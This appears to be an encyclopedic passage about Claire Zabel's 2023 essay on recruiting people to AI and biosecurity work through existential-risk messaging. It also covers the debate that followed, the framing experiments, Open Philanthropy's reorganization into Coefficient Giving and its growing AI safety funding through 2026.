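Zabel herself acknowledged the strongest evidence against her proposal. She knew relatively few people working full-time on risks from AI or biology who had come in through concern about existential risk alone, though this had become less true by 2023. She said the share who had come through effective altruism was larger than she would have expected, even allowing for recruiting's long focus on that community. This is a reason to protect the old route, as she proposed to do, but it is little evidence of what an equally serious effort to recruit people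 through concern about existential risk alone would have achieved.

Several commenters worried that priorities would change. OllieBase said he was disagreeing publicly partly because people have an incentive not to contradict funders. He argued that if the movement of the early 2010s had dropped its principles and just told people to donate to effective charities, it might have taken much longer to notice existential risk. Jelle Donders added that effective altruists will take existential risk seriously for as long as it is the most important problem, but that people recruited for existential risk alone would have no such reason to move on. He feared that this would lead to more dogmatism. Zabel accepted that the best strategy was very uncertain, but she thought the arrival of transformative technology would probably remain plausible enough to justify the focus. OllieBase found this fairly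 convincing.

William MacAskill had raised a sharper version of this worry with Alexander in 2022, saying he wanted to promote goals rather than means. People who give up beef for their health may eat more chicken, which does not help animals. In the same way, people who learn how powerful AI could be, but do not care about later generations, might decide that the benefits to themselves are worth a small risk of disaster and try to speed up its development. Zabel conceded that recruits who didn't share the movement's values would be less helpful, all else equal. She could also imagine the goals diverging, for example if the welfare of digital minds turned out to matter more than preventing misaligned AI, but she judged that these drawbacks did not outweigh the advantages. Her answer covers recruits who would help less, but MacAskill was also worried about recruits who would do harm.

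Nick Laing doubted that fear would keep people committed for long. He argued that enduring movements have a rich philosophy behind them, and that many people would agree extinction is bad but not devote their lives to preventing it. He suggested that somebody start a group against existential risk without drawing on effective altruists and see how it did. Zabel was asking for something similar, so the two disagreed mainly about the likely result.

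David Nash thought Zabel had not gone far enough. He believed more people cared about AI safety or biosecurity than about existential risk in general, especially among senior professionals in those fields. Zabel agreed that some recruiting should be for specific causes, but still thought a broader label was useful for introducing ideas the causes share.

JBentham applied her point about honesty to her own proposal. He thought it potentially dishonest to work out how to get people to do things for reasons that the recruiter does not find strongest. Zabel believed that her alternative message was true, which answers the charge of deception. But her stated aim was to make the future better for sentient beings, and a recruit who heard only about personal danger would not learn that. JBentham suggested that recruiters be open about their own views while appealing to people with different ones.

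*Tom Barnes's Quick takes* (2023) listed the essay and her program's renaming that year among the signs of a wider shift from longtermism to catastrophic risk. Barnes mildly opposed the shift because he feared it would lower the quality of the community's reasoning and lead to the neglect of longtermist work unrelated to catastrophes.

### Experiments on the message

Most of this debate took place without data. *Experiments to test EA longtermist framings and branding*, which David Moss and colleagues wrote on behalf of the research organization Rethink Priorities, proposed to collect some. Open Philanthropy covered the remaining cost. *Testing Framings of EA and Longtermism* (Rethink Priorities, 2024) reported three pilot studies.

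In one of them, about 2,100 American adults rated a set of ideas by name only, by description only, or by both. Longtermism did badly in all three conditions, and it was the idea respondents most often picked as their least favorite. "Global catastrophic risk reduction" was fairly popular. In another, about 1,200 British adults saw names together with descriptions and rated them on a seven-point scale. AI safety averaged 6.00, global catastrophic risk reduction 5.95, effective giving 5.65 and longtermism 4.75. About 78 percent of people would be expected to rate AI safety above longtermism.

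The researchers also opened prediction markets on six of the comparisons before releasing the results. Traders got four wrong, each time because they expected either effective altruism or effective giving to beat a cause focused on risk, or pandemic preparedness to interest people more than AI safety. That fits Zabel's suspicion that intuition is a poor guide here.

The results are stronger evidence against "longtermism" as a label than for her alternative. Respondents said how much they liked an idea, but someone can like AI safety without being willing to change careers for it. They were also members of the general public, not the small group that Zabel wanted to recruit. The risk descriptions mentioned threats to civilization but not the possibility that readers and their families might die. Earlier tests by the same organization, which MacAskill described in his reply to Alexander, had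 found that people responded better to "global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" than to "existential risk," the term in Zabel's proposal.

For *Impartial Intergenerational Beneficence Predicts Interest in High-Impact, Long-Term Oriented Careers*, Law, Antoniadis and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,133 undergraduates and found that those who gave future lives high and equal moral weight were more inclined toward careers with long-term impact. This suggests that a message about future generations appeals to some of the people recruiters want to reach. But when the researchers gave 816 people a thought experiment designed to strengthen that concern, their concern rose but their career-related behavior did not change. A single exercise is a weak test of what a course or a community can do over months. Still, longtermist teaching may mostly attract people who already agree with it.

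The evidence is worse for the most dramatic part of Zabel's pitch, existential risk. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about existential risk were the worst at mobilizing people in every demographic group, and messages about jobs and children were the best. The researchers wanted to build public pressure for regulation, which takes far more people than Zabel needed and far less commitment from each. They thought the existential risk messages did badly partly because people avoid reminders of their own death. They also thought that members of the AI safety community, who were moved to act by such warnings, wrongly expect everyone else to be. Zabel had made the same criticism of people who recruit through philosophy.

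## A renamed program, second thoughts and short timelines, 2023 to 2026

In 2023, the year Zabel published the essay, Open Philanthropy renamed her program, dropping both "effective altruism" and "longtermism" from the title. The division that included the program also changed its name, from the Longtermism team to the Global Catastrophic Risks team, as Open Philanthropy noted in a job listing that autumn.

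Tom Barnes asked why the name had changed in *AMA* (2023), by Ajeya Cotra, Julian Hazell and colleagues, a question-and-answer session about the jobs. Cotra, who led the funder's work on technical AI safety, replied that people don't need a longtermist philosophy to work on risks from AI or biology, and that the name should reflect this. Staff had chosen the new name from a few candidates after a survey. She said it didn't mark a sharp break with how they had been working or imply any particular change of strategy. Her colleague Luke Muehlhauser added that "global catastrophic risks" had been the division's original name.

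Cotra's reason is also the central claim of Zabel's essay, but the essay may not have caused the change. Neither Cotra nor Muehlhauser mentioned it, and colleagues could have reached the same view separately. The essay's influence is better documented at Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity and had renamed one of its cause areas from "creating a better future" to "reducing global catastrophic risks." Michael Townsend, a researcher there, said arguments in several posts, including Zabel's, were a large part of the motivation.

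### Barnes's case against the shift

On November 27, 2023, a month after Cotra's answer, Barnes set out his objections to the wider change. He guessed that the change was almost entirely due to worry about longtermism's public image. He also guessed that talking about catastrophes would bring more people and donations to work on AI and pandemics, which longtermists should welcome, but he was concerned about what would lose out.

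Some longtermist work, such as reforming institutions or investing money to do good much later, has little to do with catastrophes. Barnes also thought that ensuring survival might matter less than improving the future. Preventing extinction might raise the future from nothing to 1 percent of its potential, and making that tolerable future excellent would then be worth 99 times as much. If the future is likely to contain more suffering than happiness, perhaps because factory farming never ends, preventing extinction could do harm. Recruits who had heard only about catastrophes might never consider these possibilities.

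Barnes worried about the community's reasoning. He guessed that, if only people and animals alive today count, helping them directly does more good than preventing catastrophes, so anyone who gave up longtermism ought to change causes. He thought that people who had learned to compare causes impartially might do so, but that people recruited straight into work on catastrophes would not. He also found it somewhat deceptive to persuade people with one reason while acting on another. The speed of the change disoriented him, because the movement had promoted longtermism heavily and then dropped the word with very little acknowledgment.

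Ian David Moss disputed the guess about cost-effectiveness. He said his organization, the Effective Institutions Project, had made rough estimates that favored preventing catastrophes even over ten years, for donors willing to act on very uncertain numbers. But priorities can change for many reasons, so Barnes's point about habits of reasoning holds even if Moss is right.

Zabel replied two days after Barnes posted. She agreed with some of his concerns and thought they deserved a lot of weight, but wrote, "This isn't mostly a PR thing for me." As evidence, she pointed to her draft from the summer of 2022, before FTX collapsed. The date is weaker evidence about why other organizations changed their language a year later. In her account, many recruiters already wanted to interest people in AI or catastrophic risk, and used the older terms mainly because they had inherited them. She had since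 come to expect transformative AI sooner, which substantially strengthened her preference for "global catastrophic risk" over "longtermism."

### The handover and the turn toward AI

Zabel stopped leading the program early in 2024. Berger wrote in *Introducing Open Philanthropy's New Leadership Team* that she had led it for more than five years and had spent the past year looking for a chance to step back. So she was already thinking of leaving when she published her advice to recruiters. She had not decided what to do next but continued to oversee the biosecurity team, which Andrew Snyder-Beattie led.

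Berger made Eli Rose the interim leader of capacity building while Open Philanthropy searched for a permanent one. Rose has since introduced himself on the forum simply as the team's leader. Open Philanthropy's staff list showed Rose as a program officer when it put the program's total to date at more than 1,270 grants and $440 million.

Open Philanthropy also replaced its 2021 call for outreach projects with two new calls for proposals. One covers catastrophic risk, effective altruism and other topics, and the other is only for building capacity to deal with transformative AI. The AI call is open to training programs, events, local groups and media. Its hypothetical examples include a retreat for law students, a conference for economists, and an online course for software engineers who want to protect AI models from theft or attack. The AI call is closer to the recruiting for specific causes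 that David Nash had wanted than to Zabel's broader message about existential risk.

Open Philanthropy stopped paying stipends to undergraduate organizers but kept them for graduate students who organized groups outside effective altruism. Rose explained in January 2025 that paying graduate students for their time was less unusual than paying undergraduates, and that graduate students gave up more by volunteering. The program continued to support the effective altruism movement, including by funding CEA.

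When Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, it divided the program's work between a fund for transformative AI and one for catastrophic risks in general. It said that the team's members, structure and work had not changed.

### MacAskill's post and her reply

In October 2025, William MacAskill returned to Zabel's essay in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (MacAskill, 2025), quoting her recommendation that recruiters emphasize existential risk more, and effective altruism and longtermism less. He said this might have been good advice at the time, but he thought the collapse of FTX and the surge of interest in AI had since pushed the movement too far in that direction.

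MacAskill wanted effective altruism to help society through the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. This would include questions outside ordinary AI safety, such as whether AI systems have welfare or rights, how they affect public debate, and whether a small group could use them to seize power. He rejected both a retreat to global health and animal welfare and the view that effective altruism was a legacy movement that could fade away now that AI safety had its own institutions.

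He suggested that such questions should make up at least 30 percent of what the movement teaches, and that about 15 percent of its people should work mainly on them for now. He argued that many fellowships train AI safety researchers, and some employers pay them around $1 million a year, while almost nothing leads people into the neglected areas. He thought effective altruists were well suited to these areas because they take ethics seriously and are quick to change their minds.

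MacAskill's evidence that the shift had gone too far was mostly his own impressions. He said that AI safety groups were often displacing effective altruism groups at universities, that the forum had become "pretty underwhelming," and that most of the movement's leading thinkers seemed to have abandoned it. He acknowledged that he was unusually interested in the areas he wanted to promote.

Zabel replied in a comment, speaking only for herself. She agreed that "the pendulum has swung too far in the other direction" and was glad he was pushing back. She accepted his core argument that effective altruists had a very important role in the questions raised by AGI. She wrote that they were among the people most likely to study these questions rigorously, and that their values were likely to lead to compassionate and open-minded proposals.

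She wanted to clarify his remark about abandonment. In her view, much of the movement's intellectual core had stopped treating effective altruism as the way to achieve their goals, but most of these people still held its values and pursued those goals for the same reasons. She thought many who had gone quiet in the movement were still working hard, for instance on reducing AI risk. MacAskill strongly agreed, though neither gave any figures, and he thought it a shame that others might take this for abandonment.

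The reply changed Zabel's advice about emphasis more than the argument behind it, and she withdrew no part of the essay's central claim. She had proposed only a limited shift, so she can consistently think that the shift was right at first and later went too far.

Zabel's 2023 judgment that broader recruiting was worthwhile even if recruits didn't share the movement's values now looks weaker. MacAskill listed AI welfare, Zabel's example of where the goals might diverge, among the movement's neglected priorities. She wanted effective altruists to work on such questions partly because of their values. Fear for one's own family is a good reason to prevent extinction, but it gives little guidance on how to treat an AI system. Zabel did not say how far recruiters should now move back toward seeking people who share the movement's values.

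### The short timelines team

Zabel launched the Short Timelines Special Projects team in 2025 and is now its managing director, according to Coefficient Giving. In a November 2025 job listing, *Senior Generalist Roles on our Global Catastrophic Risks Team*, the funder said the team would work on projects that would be useful if transformative AI arrived before most of the people who matter understood how fast it was advancing.

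The funder's other AI teams each cover a subject, such as policy or technical research, and plan for a range of dates when transformative AI might arrive. Zabel's team plans for the early dates. The difference matters most for investments that take years to show results, including many of the grants her old program made. A course that leads students into AI safety may take five years to produce a researcher, so it achieves little if transformative AI arrives in two. But a funder averaging over all the possible dates could still consider the course the best choice, and might end up with almost nothing ready for the early dates.

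The team is also less tied to making grants. Coefficient Giving's *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, a 2026 job listing, states the team's mission as ensuring that money improves outcomes wherever it can in a world of short timelines. The team may design a new organization and recruit a founder, bring together people who should be talking, or work with companies. Max Daniel, who had evaluated Wytham Abbey, became a senior program officer on the team, and Moritz von Knebel joined as chief of staff in May 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's *Moritz von Knebel*.

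The most detailed account of its plans is in Coefficient Giving's *Research Officer / Senior Researcher / Research Director (GCR)*, a job listing from June 2026. One project was to look for ways to spend tens of billions of dollars or more on a single effort. For example, researchers would study how nonprofits could secure computing power before or during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves AI. Another project was to study which physical technologies from such a period could be decisive, when they might arrive, what could hold them back, and what to do about them. These technologies included nanotechnology and machines that copy themselves. The listing included no results.

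Coefficient Giving considered transformative AI plausible within one to four years. It argued that the team did not need to be certain of this, because the downside of preparing was probably much smaller than that of being caught unprepared, and much of the work would be useful on any timeline. But the funder also described hiring as its "binding constraint," so the downside of preparing includes losing whatever work the team's members would otherwise have done.

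The work also has to do without the kind of evidence global health charities use. In a forum comment from about 2025, Zabel noted that GiveWell relies on studies that can take many years, while a line of AI safety research can go in and out of fashion within a few. An organization that works with one political party may lose much of its expected value after an election. She thought such rapid change made any single estimate of cost-effectiveness in AI less useful.

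### Whether people are still the limit

Funding has returned on a much larger scale than in 2022. The figures below come from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a September 2026 post evidently written by Emily Oehlsen, who leads the division.

| Commitments | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and field-building | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
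| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million by September |

In August 2026, the funder committed $352 million to the AI work, slightly more than in all of 2025. These totals cover much more than Zabel's old program, which committed about $60 million in 2021. They also seem to exclude most AI policy grants. The policy team moved over $140 million in 2025, and adding this to the 2025 figures gives at least $556 million. This fits the forecast in *Open Phil's GCR team is growing*, where Rosenfeld and maura (2025) expected "well over $500M" for AI and biosecurity that year.

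Oehlsen wrote that a lack of staff time was the main thing preventing the division from doing more. Each grantmaker was responsible for more than $10 million a year on average, and many directed over $50 million in their first year. Her remedies resemble Zabel's from 2022. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its investigator, and the funder has removed steps that delayed grants clearly above the funding bar. Twelve days after its first conversation with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million for him to help start an AI safety institute. Faster approval also leaves less time to find problems, and Zabel's team had funded the purchase of Wytham Abbey under similar pressure to spend.

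The shortage of grantmakers persisted when money was less plentiful. In October 2023, less than a year after FTX failed, Cotra wrote in *New roles on my team* that every team in the division, including Zabel's, was "heavily capacity constrained." But the funder's hiring standards may explain part of the shortage. Rose said that month that some hiring rounds had ended without a hire, and that his team would often have hired nobody if the best one to three candidates had not been available. He guessed, without much confidence, that the bar had been somewhat too high. Most of the statements about scarce staff also come from recruitment notices, where there is an incentive to stress how much each hire matters.

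Founders are also scarce. Coefficient Giving said in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that it and other funders received no promising applications for most of the activities they wanted to support. Ryan Fugate, not Zabel, led its main response, Project Tailwind, which launched in September 2026 to find and fund people who could start ambitious AI safety projects.

In a forum comment she wrote after her reply to MacAskill, probably at the end of 2025, Zabel said there seemed to be more funding gaps than a few years earlier. She thought this was partly because there were more good projects and partly because large and small funders were passing over promising ones. She encouraged longtime members of the movement to reconsider how much they gave and where, though she still expected most of her own impact to come from her career.

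Her comment is compatible with Oehlsen's account, because good applicants can go unfunded when a funder has plenty of money but too few people to assess proposals. Oehlsen also expected to keep refusing good proposals to concentrate on the most important ones. Donors who can find and judge good projects themselves are therefore still useful, even though the largest funder is short of staff rather than money.

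Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Berger expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American giving if Anthropic and OpenAI went public. MacAskill agreed that labor was scarcer than money "for now," but expected this to change as AI became able to do more jobs. An organization could then buy as much AI labor as it could afford without recruiting anyone.
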